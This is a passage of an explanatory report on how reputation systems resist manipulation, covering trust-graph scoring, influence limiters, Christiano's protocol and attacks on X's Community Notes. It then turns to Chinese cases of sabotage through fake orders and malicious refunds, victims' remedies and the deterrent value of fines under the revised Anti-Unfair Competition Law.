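In the marketplace of four, Tom's score under this method is 41.7 percent if the walk can start with anyone. These scores are separate probabilities, so they don't add up to 1. Nobody endorses Mark, so a walk reaches him only by starting there, and his influence on Tom is 4.2 points. If Mark withdraws his endorsement of Ella, Tom's score falls to 37.5 percent, and no other choice of links by Mark would lower it further. Hopcroft and Sheldon also prove that no account can use its own links to overtake another with at least twice its score.

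Sybils help Mark only if some walks start from them. If he adds two and walks start equally often from each of the six accounts, he can reduce Tom's score to 25 percent. If every walk starts from Ella, Mark cannot affect Tom's score of 33.3 percent, with or without Sybils.

Mark can still lower Tom's score by earning endorsements, which the theorem doesn't cover. If he earns half of Ella's vote, as before, Tom's score falls to 18.2 percent, even though Mark still endorses her. The method also uses only endorsements, so, like EigenTrust, it can't take honest warnings into account.

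Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, tested a version in which every walk starts with the person asking for the score. They prove that a manipulator who has withdrawn all endorsements of others gains nothing more by adding Sybils. In simulations with 500 genuine accounts, a manipulator with 50 Sybils hardly changed its rank, but it could rise a long way when walks started anywhere.

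The researchers also measured how often honest users found a reliable trading partner by following the scores. In networks with few links, the personalized version did best once more than 4 percent of accounts were manipulating. In networks with many links, it did best above 10 percent, and a plain average of ratings did best below that. Simulated accounts could rate only accounts they had dealt with, and the Sybils could praise their owner but not criticise others. A plain average would do much worse on a site where Sybils could rate a chosen target down.

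### The influence limiter: credit for accurate ratings

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, describes an influence limiter for recommender systems, which predict how much a person will like something from other people's ratings. The limiter checks raters against that person's later experience and doesn't need a trust graph.

Suppose the system is predicting how much Ella will like Tom's shop. When Mark gives the shop one star, the system records how far his rating moved the prediction. If Ella later rates the shop herself, the system compares her rating with the prediction, and Mark gains credit for having moved it closer to her opinion or loses credit for having moved it further away. The system limits the effect of his next rating so that the harm it could do never exceeds his credit plus a small starting allowance.

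Each new account starts with an allowance of c/n, where c is the total damage the operator will tolerate and n is the number of fake accounts it expects an attacker to have. If the operator tolerates 10 units of prediction error from up to 1,000 fake accounts, each new account starts with 0.01 units. Under what Resnick and Sami call mild technical assumptions, the damage these accounts cause minus the good they do can't exceed 10 units across all items, whatever the accounts do.

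The system also limits honest newcomers' first ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that the information it discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). With c equal to 1, protecting against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 therefore only doubles this limit. Resnick and Sami also prove that no system with the same protection can do fundamentally better. A recommender that withstood unlimited fake accounts would have to ignore every rater, because the loss grows without limit as n does.

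A limit on total damage still allows the damage to be concentrated on one target. Mark could earn credit by rating fifty other shops accurately and then use all of it against Tom. Tom would be worse off, even though the system as a whole would be no worse off than before Mark joined. And if the bad prediction keeps Ella from trying Tom's shop, she never rates it, so the system has no rating from her with which to penalize Mark. Resnick and Sami list adjusting for this kind of selection as future work. They also measure only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, so an attacker might do further harm through its effect on later predictions.

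### Christiano's guarantee

In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) considers a harder problem, in which two people meet at random each round and can choose to deal with each other, but each learns only their own gain or loss. If Alice does Bob a favour and Bob reports that it did him no good, Alice may have lied about the favour, Bob may be lying about the result, or the favour may have failed by bad luck. Nobody else can tell which happened, so they can't distinguish slander from an honest report.

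In this protocol, a central planner keeps a probability, starting at 1, that each pair of people should deal with each other. After each result, the planner adjusts the probabilities without trying to find the liar, cutting some groups off from each other and joining others. Over time, people who benefit from dealing with each other end up doing so, and those who exploit them get fewer chances.

The guarantee compares the total gain of any group of honest users with what they would have gained by dealing only with each other from the start. With N users and T rounds, they fall short of this by at most a constant times ρ × ∛(N × T²), where ρ is the largest possible gain or loss from one deal. If a share α of users is honest and there are k rounds per user, the average shortfall per honest user and round is at most proportional to:

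ρ / (α × ∛k)

Running eight times as many rounds therefore halves the limit, which doesn't depend on the size of the community. Honest users can be a small minority, but if only a tenth of users are honest, the limit is ten times as high as if all of them were. In the published version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) stresses that this works without repeated dealings between the same people. The earlier version also includes a proof that honest users must collectively lose an amount proportional to at least ρ × √k for each dishonest user just to identify the dishonest ones.

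The guarantee needs either a trusted central party or all three of verifiable identities, a way to broadcast messages to everyone, and a shared source of random numbers. Honest users also have to follow the protocol even when they could gain by deviating. If attackers could freely create fake identities (Sybils), α would be tiny and the guarantee worthless, which fits Resnick and Sami's result.

Even where all this holds, the guarantee protects a group's total, not each member. If slander cost Tom half his customers and they did almost as well elsewhere, their total would barely change. The protocol also only accepts or rejects proposed deals. Christiano says it suits someone who has found an item and wants to know whether to trust the seller, but not someone choosing the best of hundreds of sellers, as Tom's customers would be if he competes with hundreds of similar shops.

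### Community Notes under attack

Few platforms publish enough about their defences for outsiders to test them. X (formerly Twitter) is an exception because it publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, a system that lets contributors attach corrections to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows the note to everyone only if its score is high enough. The score belongs to a note rather than a person or business, but a contributor can rate down an accurate note to keep it hidden, much as someone can damage a shop's reputation with false claims.

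The system looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. It explains each rating by this formula, with the values fitted to all the ratings at once:

rating ≈ μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(u) is how generous rater u is, and f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on a scale that mostly reflects political leaning. The note's score, i(n), is what remains after accounting for these. Support from one side of the scale raises f(n) more than i(n), so a thousand like-minded accounts raise the score much less than they would raise an average. X normally publishes a note if i(n) reaches 0.40 and the note is not too one-sided.

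Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters were manipulators, who deliberately voted down helpful notes with one political leaning and rated all others honestly. When manipulators made up about 20 percent of raters, X's algorithm published none of the targeted helpful notes, and the other notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised, preferred to rate their own side's notes, or preferred to rate only the other side's, 5 percent manipulators could be enough to suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes.

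X's code includes a filter that drops raters who disagree with the final result in more than a third of cases. In a simulation where bad raters voted down every helpful note, the filter worked until they made up about 12 percent of raters. Beyond that, their votes changed the results the filter compared them with, so it no longer dropped them.

Truong and colleagues' simulation can't show how often this happens on X, because they had to invent the raters' motives. Even with honest raters, 30 to 40 percent of helpful notes went unpublished in the simplest setting, so a contributor whose note stays hidden can't tell whether somebody attacked it. A drop in the number of published notes from one side could be a warning sign, but the algorithm often misjudges which side a note is on.

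More than a million people had rated notes by mid-2025, so a conspiracy of 5% of raters would be large, but hiding a single note takes far fewer. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a handful of extra ratings could bring down many published notes if they came from accounts whose past ratings made them appear to hold different views. Most of the paper is about pushing poor notes up, for which it estimates that ten accounts and ten ratings would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers.

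Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at X, which gives them inside knowledge but also an interest in how the system looks. They tested only the central formula. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, and in some cases a published note disappears only when its score falls below 0.39 rather than 0.40. Other rules could make an attack easier. For example, a note that many raters tag as unreliable needs a score of 0.50 to be shown.

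In response, X began to compare each note's score with a second score based only on ratings it requested from randomly chosen contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note as helpful. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask, so if X asked 1 percent of accounts, getting ten ratings into the sample would take about 1,000 accounts and cost roughly $3,000 instead of $30.

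As Selvam and colleagues describe it, however, the new check can only block notes, so it makes false notes harder to promote but can't rescue accurate ones that attackers have voted down. A random sample could guard against both attacks if X also published notes that did well in the sample but badly elsewhere. That would be slower, since X would have to wait for enough people to answer.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, points out that X's formula treats each note as if it had about nine extra ratings of zero, so a note with few ratings needs a very good average. These zeros hold every new note down, whereas extra ratings at a typical level would protect a small shop from slander. Of the roughly 530,000 unpublished notes that passed every other test, about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. A mildly favourable rating can even push a note just above the limit back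 below it.

Laprevotte's alternative publishes a note if the support and opposition from each side are at least as favourable as they were for five notes that X had already published, and would still be after one more strongly hostile rating. An additional favourable rating can never cause a note to lose its published status. When Laprevotte replayed 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule published 75 percent of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others. Randomly chosen contributors rated the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X had published.

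Adding the rule to X's system reduced the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4 to 5.6 percent. But it also raised the share of targeted notes that five accounts could get published from 4.0 to 17.7 percent. Changes that make good notes harder to hide tend to make bad notes easier to publish, just as giving complaints less weight protects both honest sellers and cheats. Laprevotte found that a further safety margin against promotion narrowed the gap, but the system then published fewer notes and took longer to publish them.

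### The designs compared

None of these mathematical designs applies directly to AI-written answers, where the evidence is text that anyone can publish. An AI company could borrow from them, for example by giving a new website little influence until its claims have proved accurate. That would stop an attacker with a new site, but Reboot Online published its accusations against Fred Brazeal on ten existing ones. Ignoring all user-written pages stopped the planted recommendations that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it also made the reports worse.

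In the table, "strong" means that an attacker gains little from extra accounts or false statements, "partial" means that the design makes the attack harder or limits the damage, and a dash means that it does little or nothing against that route. "Impractical" means that the design would defeat the purpose of the system. For example, a fraud detector that counted only positive evidence couldn't detect fraud. Nobody has tested most of these combinations, so the entries are mainly inferred from how each design works.

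| Design | Ratings | Framing | Association | Reports | AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive evidence only | Strong, except against displacement | Impractical | Impractical | Impractical | Impractical |
| Purchase required | Partial | – | – | Partial | – |
| Target's prior consent | Partial | Partial | Strong | – | – |
| Only links the target created | – | – | Strong | – | – |
| Ignoring suspect evidence | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
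| Human check before a penalty | – | Partial | Partial | Partial | – |
| Median or trimmed mean | Partial | – | – | – | – |
| SumUp | Strong, if voters share a trust graph | – | – | Partial | – |
| Hitting time | Strong, except against displacement | – | – | – | – |
| Influence limiter | Partial | – | – | – | – |
| Christiano's protocol | Partial | – | – | – | – |
| Bridging, as in Community Notes | Partial | – | – | – | – |

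## Can a victim get the score corrected, and does the law deter attackers?

When a scoring design fails to stop an attack, the target has to get the false evidence removed. A shop has to notice that its score has fallen, find out why, prove that somebody else produced the evidence and regain its ranking. A cake shop in Guangzhou managed most of this, largely because its attackers were careless.

*蛋糕店同行组织虚假下单刷差评，商家该如何维权？* (南方法治, 2026) describes a cake shop owner it calls Zheng. On 12 May 2024, a woman who had ordered from his shop on a takeaway platform phoned to tell him that a broker named Gan had hired her to order and then ask for a refund within two hours. Gan demanded refunds on 29 orders and threatened bad reviews, claiming that the buyers had meant to place fake orders with another cake shop nearby and had picked the wrong one. Zhang, who had just opened the other shop, texted the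 same story and threatened to send Zheng 3,000 orders in an hour.

A few days later Zheng found a screenshot of his shop in a chat group for the trade, where Zhang had offered 8,888 yuan to anyone who could bring it down. Eleven of the 29 orders had led to one- or two-star reviews. Zheng sued both of them.

The Guangzhou Internet Court concluded that Zhang and Gan had very probably acted together. The two shops' names were easy to tell apart, and someone buying fake orders to promote their own shop has no reason to leave bad ratings. The court ordered them to delete the reviews and pay Zheng 10,000 yuan, including his costs. He had asked for more than 20,000.

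### Noticing the fall and finding its cause

Without the phone call, Zheng would have had to spot the attack in his own figures. A shop that gets 1,000 orders a month and refunds 3 percent of them makes 30 refunds, give or take about five. Another 29 would nearly double that number, and the owner could hardly miss it. At the same refund rate, a shop with 10,000 orders makes about 300 refunds, give or take 17, so 29 more would look like a slightly bad month. They would also do little harm, raising the refund rate only from 3 to 3.3 percent.

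Some sabotage doesn't look unusual until a customer complains. Huang, who sells phone chargers, took back ten orders from one buyer, who had used two accounts at three of his shops. The shrink-wrap looked intact, so he sent the returned boxes to other customers, and one of them found soil inside, according to China Central Television's *买家钻平台“仅退款”空子被拘* (2026). The buyer wanted free chargers and probably didn't care about Huang's reputation. But the customer's complaint was true, and a bad review would have been too.

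A shop that loses its place in search results may not know whether the platform punished it or whether other shops did better. Since 1 February 2026, Chinese platforms that act against a merchant have had to state the facts, reasons and basis for the decision, under Article 19 of the *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), a set of measures on platform rules. They must also offer a convenient way to appeal, and must review appeals promptly. If software alone handled the appeal, the merchant can insist on a human decision.

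This would have helped the competitor that Taobao demoted in the 2014 case, because Taobao would have had to disclose that it suspected fake orders. It probably wouldn't have helped the umbrella shop. Article 19 covers steps taken against someone for breaking a rule, and a shop that ranks lower because its average rating has fallen hasn't broken one.

The measures also do little to enforce this duty. They set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for platforms that unreasonably restrict the right to appeal, but none for platforms that fail to give reasons or refuse a human review. Regulators can summon the platform's managers and tell them to correct the problem.

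### Proving who did it

A merchant who knows the cause still needs proof. In late April 2026, nearly three months after the measures took effect, a durian seller named Cheng received a refund request for an order worth 190.71 yuan. The buyer's photo showed firm flesh on one side of the fruit and black mould on the other. This made no sense to Cheng, because the fruit had been shipped chilled and had arrived the next day. He had a video of the fruit from when he packed it. The platform approved the refund at about 10:50 a.m. and rejected his appeal at about 11:30, according to China National Radio's *“仅退款”换马甲？* (2026).

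Cheng then travelled about 1,600 kilometres to the next province. The delivery address was a parcel collection point, and the buyer had used a false name. Cheng went from village to village until he found his packaging in a bin, without the fruit. On his second trip, he took the police a written complaint and printed evidence, and the buyer admitted faking the photo. The police detained the buyer for seven days. The platform paid Cheng back only after that, by which time he had spent more than 5,000 yuan.

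The platform told Cheng that it had believed the photo because the buyer's account was new and had no record of malicious refunds. That was weak evidence of honesty, because a new account has no history. Relying on it also favours anyone who opens a new account for each false claim.

A merchant attacked by a rival has the same problem as Cheng, whose buyer wanted free fruit. If each false order is worth little, investigating it costs more than accepting the loss. Merchants also have to collect evidence before they know they will need it. Liu Feng sold a Bluetooth speaker and got back a packet of cotton swabs, but he hadn't filmed himself opening the parcel, so he couldn't show that the buyer had swapped the contents.

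Wu Jiao, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told China Central Television that genuine and malicious claims aren't hard to tell apart. Genuine customers can usually show that the product was faulty or that the seller broke the contract, while malicious ones usually can't produce the goods or explain contradictions in their evidence. That may well be true in court, where a judge can ask for the goods. These tests are less useful to a platform that decides an appeal in 40 minutes, and an honest buyer may also have thrown away mouldy fruit. Bad ratings are even harder to verify, because a customer who found a cake too sweet has no evidence to show.

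Platforms have the best evidence. Beijing Youth Daily's *以刑事追责筑牢“仅退款”规则的善意边界* (2026) reports that a man named Chen, after failing to get refunds by inventing faults, placed more than 2,700 malicious orders with over 900 shops in three years. That is an average of three orders per shop, too few for any shop to have recognised a campaign. The platform's records would have shown that all the orders came from the same person, or at least from linked accounts.

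The editorial *“恶意退款”屡禁不绝，堵住“0元购”漏洞，平台不可隐身缺位* (杜, 2026) argues that platforms fail to use such records because they compete for buyers, who can easily switch to another platform. Platforms therefore side with buyers, grant refunds quickly and demote shops after complaints. One shop in Guangzhou refused to refund a houseplant that had died six months after the sale, and the buyer's repeated complaints led to the shop's closure. Chen Yinjiang of the China Law Society's consumer protection research association adds that platforms make the refund rules and benefit from them, while merchants pay the refunds.

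Under Article 21 of the measures, platforms must divide the burden of proof fairly. A platform that makes it easier for one side to prove its case must also look for people who abuse that advantage. Cheng has seen little change. He told China National Radio that refunds without a return still affect 3 to 4 percent of his orders each month. Several platforms have renamed "refund only" to "refund first" or "refund without return", but some merchants said the platform still refunds the buyer first and leaves the seller to pursue the buyer.

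A victim can also report the attack to market inspectors, who have more power to investigate. Under China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, they can search a suspect's premises, copy business records and, with approval from their superiors, check bank accounts. Others with relevant information, which would include the platform, must hand it over. Access to bank accounts is probably the most useful power, because police traced the umbrella shop's attackers by following the money. Anyone may file a report, and if they give their name and supply evidence, inspectors must tell them the outcome.

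### Winning back the rank

Proving an attack doesn't automatically restore the score. Zheng had sued only Zhang and Gan, so the judgment didn't require the platform to remove the 29 refunds from his shop's refund rate. News of the ruling came more than two years after the attack. A court can order somebody to delete a review, but by then a small shop may have lost its regular customers.

Compensation could make up for some of this. The court in Zheng's case treated an online shop as virtual property and inferred from the platform's rules that refunds and low ratings would reduce the shop's exposure and search rank. It set the compensation by taking into account the number of refunds and bad reviews, the cost of making the cakes and the attackers' malice, without requiring Zheng to calculate exactly how many sales he had lost.

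Suing under the revised competition law may be harder. It bases compensation on the victim's actual loss or the attacker's profit. If neither can be determined, a court may award up to 5 million yuan, but only for confusing customers over a brand or stealing trade secrets. Victims of sabotage through fake orders can't get this award, although they would have as much trouble calculating their losses. Mai Yinghua, the judge who handled Zheng's case, said victims can sue either under the competition law or over damage to their virtual property. For a small shop, the property claim may currently be the better choice.

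### What China's revised competition law bans

In May 2024, the month of the attack on Zheng, China's market regulator published rules on online competition. *关于《网络反不正当竞争暂行规定》的解读* (2024), the regulator's explanation of these rules, lists fake orders aimed at competitors among several newer practices that are harder to detect. Since 15 October 2025, the last paragraph of Article 13 of the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has prohibited businesses from abusing platform rules to direct fake transactions, false reviews or malicious returns at another business, or getting others to do so, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition.

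China's ban on fake transactions and abusive returns covers acts against other businesses, according to the Chinese text reproduced in Wei's comparison and a translation by the law firm Marks & Clerk (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law*, another law firm's summary, instead describes the ban as covering attempts to boost one's own sales. A different article of the law deals with false claims about a company's own sales and reviews.

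The paragraph would cover Zhang, who ran a rival shop, and a company like the one behind the umbrella attacks. It would probably cover Gan too, since the law defines a business as anyone who sells goods or provides services, and Gan sold a service of sorts. It wouldn't cover an ordinary customer with a grudge. Chen was convicted of sabotaging production and operation, under the same article as the Taobao shopkeeper who framed his competitor, and sentenced to a year and a half in prison. The judiciary then published Chen's case as a reference for other courts, so the objection that the article covers only physical destruction seems to carry less weight in practice now.

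Breaking Article 13 can lead to a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or 1 million to 5 million in serious cases. Before the revision, the upper limits were 500,000 and 3 million. Spreading false information about another business carries the same fines, and the two no longer have to be competitors. In those cases, the regulator can also order the offender to undo the damage to the victim's reputation. The law doesn't provide for such an order after fake orders or returns, though a victim may need one just as much.

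The law also applies to conduct abroad that harms businesses in China, though Marks & Clerk think it is not yet clear how this will work. Collecting a fine from an anonymous person in another country would be difficult in any case.

Platforms also have new duties under Article 21 of the law. They must accept complaints about unfair competition, act against merchants who engage in it, keep records and report to the regulator. The law sets no specific fine for platforms that neglect this. The duty also begins only when the platform discovers that one of its own merchants is responsible, which the victim usually can't prove.

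### The first cases

Regulators had punished similar conduct before the revised law took effect. On 27 June 2025, the day China's legislature passed it, the market regulator publicised five cases of unfair online competition, including one that involved damaging competitors' credit ratings through excessive returns (MLex's *China's SAMR reveals five cases of unfair competition in platform economy* (2025)). In January 2026 it publicised eight more, including a fine on a firm in Xinxiang for disrupting a platform's review algorithm (Digital Policy Alert's *Xinxiang Municipal Market Supervision Bureau fined Jiayou Network Technology* (2026)). It is unclear whether that firm had improved its own reviews or damaged somebody else's.

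The regulator's notice of 25 March 2026, *市场监管总局关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国反不正当竞争法》的通知*, instructs local offices to look harder for fake transactions, false reviews and malicious returns that abuse platform rules. It also asks for prompt action on the first cases of new kinds of unfair competition. The regulator plans further regulations on online competition, and plans to have large platforms' records of how they handled unfair competition sent to its systems automatically. These automatic transfers could help victims most, because inspectors could compare complaints from many shops without waiting for each shop to prove its own case.

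Enforcement seems to be increasing. Chinese authorities handled about 14,700 unfair competition cases of all kinds in 2025, 1,932 of them online, and collected 615 million yuan in fines and confiscated money (李 and 赵, 2026, *2025年我国查处各类不正当竞争案件1.47万件*). In the first half of 2026 they handled 11,465 cases, including 2,005 for online false advertising or disparagement alone (孙, 2026, *上半年全国共查办不正当竞争案件11465件*). But these figures don't show how many cases involved attacks on a rival's score. The average penalty in 2025 was about 42,000 yuan, less than half the minimum fine for breaking Article 13, so only a minority of cases can have ended in a fine that large.

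Courts have had an easier time with attackers who publish under their own names. In September 2026 最高人民法院 (2026), China's Supreme People's Court, published nine model cases on unfair competition. In one, a software company used AI to mass-produce fake reviews of another firm's products and attract readers to its own. According to Legal Daily's *莫将虚假测评当作竞争武器* (2026), it posted the reviews on its own website with links to its products, so nobody had to trace the author. In another, a battery maker edited a test video to make a competitor's batteries appear to catch fire easily, and had to pay more than 100,000 yuan.

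None of the nine cases involved fake orders, ratings or returns aimed at a rival. The AI case relied on the law's general ban on unfair competition, and Judge Mai mentioned the new paragraph of Article 13 only when commenting on Zheng's case afterwards. So no well-known court ruling yet shows what a victim has to prove under the new ban on sabotage through platforms.

### Would the penalties put a rival off?

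An attacker who thinks only about money weighs the expected profit against the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment. In the 2014 attack on Taobao, for example, the competitor lost an estimated 159,000 yuan, and 1,500 fake orders would have cost about 12,000 yuan at the umbrella attackers' price. If half of the competitor's loss went to the attacker, the attack would have made a profit of 67,500 yuan. The table shows how likely punishment would have to be to make such an attack unprofitable.

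| Penalty | Amount in yuan | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation on the scale of Zheng's | 10,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Minimum fine under Article 13 | 100,000 | 68% |
| Minimum fine plus full compensation | 259,000 | 26% |
| Minimum fine in a serious case | 1,000,000 | 7% |
| Maximum fine | 5,000,000 | 1.4% |

Compensation alone is a poor deterrent, even when it covers the victim's whole loss. Full compensation of 159,000 yuan would deter this attack only if the attacker expected to pay at least 42 percent of the time. Most victims get less help from their attackers than Zheng did, so the usual chance of having to pay is probably far lower. The fines can deter attackers even at much lower odds of paying, if regulators treat such attacks as serious.

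Attacking many targets is riskier. If each attack had a 5 percent chance of being traced to the attacker, someone who attacked 100 shops would almost certainly be caught at least once. Those 100 attacks, if they were like this one, would also earn 6.75 million yuan, more than the maximum fine for a serious case, so prison is a greater threat to serial attackers than the fine.

The calculation also assumes that attackers know the law, which some people at the company behind the umbrella attacks apparently didn't. Awareness may grow as cases become better known. Extortionists abroad and people with nothing to lose would care less about any of these amounts. Nobody has measured whether the new ban has reduced sabotage. A rise in cases wouldn't show that it had failed, because inspectors who look harder will find more.

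### How much should platforms tell a victim?

Most of these obstacles would be smaller if platforms showed targets the evidence against them, since a target can't rebut evidence without seeing it. Amazon's sellers and the Serbian news outlets couldn't see the records behind their suspensions. Cheng learned how weak the platform's reasoning was only because the platform told him about the buyer's new account.

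That explanation would be just as useful to a dishonest buyer. The platform can't restrict explanations to the innocent, because it doesn't know who they are. In the imaginary marketplace with a million shops, about 67 cheats would get an explanation from the better detector for every honest shop that did.

Secrecy protects a platform less than this suggests. Amazon's suspension criteria leaked through bribes, and researchers worked out a close copy of TripAdvisor's secret ranking formula. Publishing the code for Community Notes helps attackers too, but X has used researchers' findings to strengthen the system.

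A framed shop needs to know which orders look fake and when they arrived, so that it can check its messages and contact the buyers. It doesn't need the detector's formula. A shop that bought the fake orders itself already knows about them, but a full list would show it which ones the platform had missed. If the platform disclosed a random 100 of 1,200 suspicious orders, an honest shop could start investigating, but a cheating shop couldn't tell whether the platform had missed the others.

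Buyers' names and addresses are more sensitive. Cheng found his buyer by walking through villages, reading door numbers and searching bins, and he had to run off and call the police when the conversation turned angry. That buyer had lied, but a merchant could track down an honest customer who complained about mouldy fruit in the same way, and people who expect that will stop writing honest reviews. The platform could instead tell the merchant that 17 of the 20 complainants had also complained about the same 30 shops, without naming the complainants.

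The names could go to someone who must stay neutral. 杜 proposes a cheap online channel for submitting evidence and settling small disputes, so merchants don't have to travel to another province over a few dozen yuan. An arbitrator there could compare the merchant's packing video with the platform's data on the buyer, without either side having to show its evidence to the other. Chinese platforms must now keep records of the unfair competition they discover among their merchants, but the law doesn't give the victim a right to see those records.
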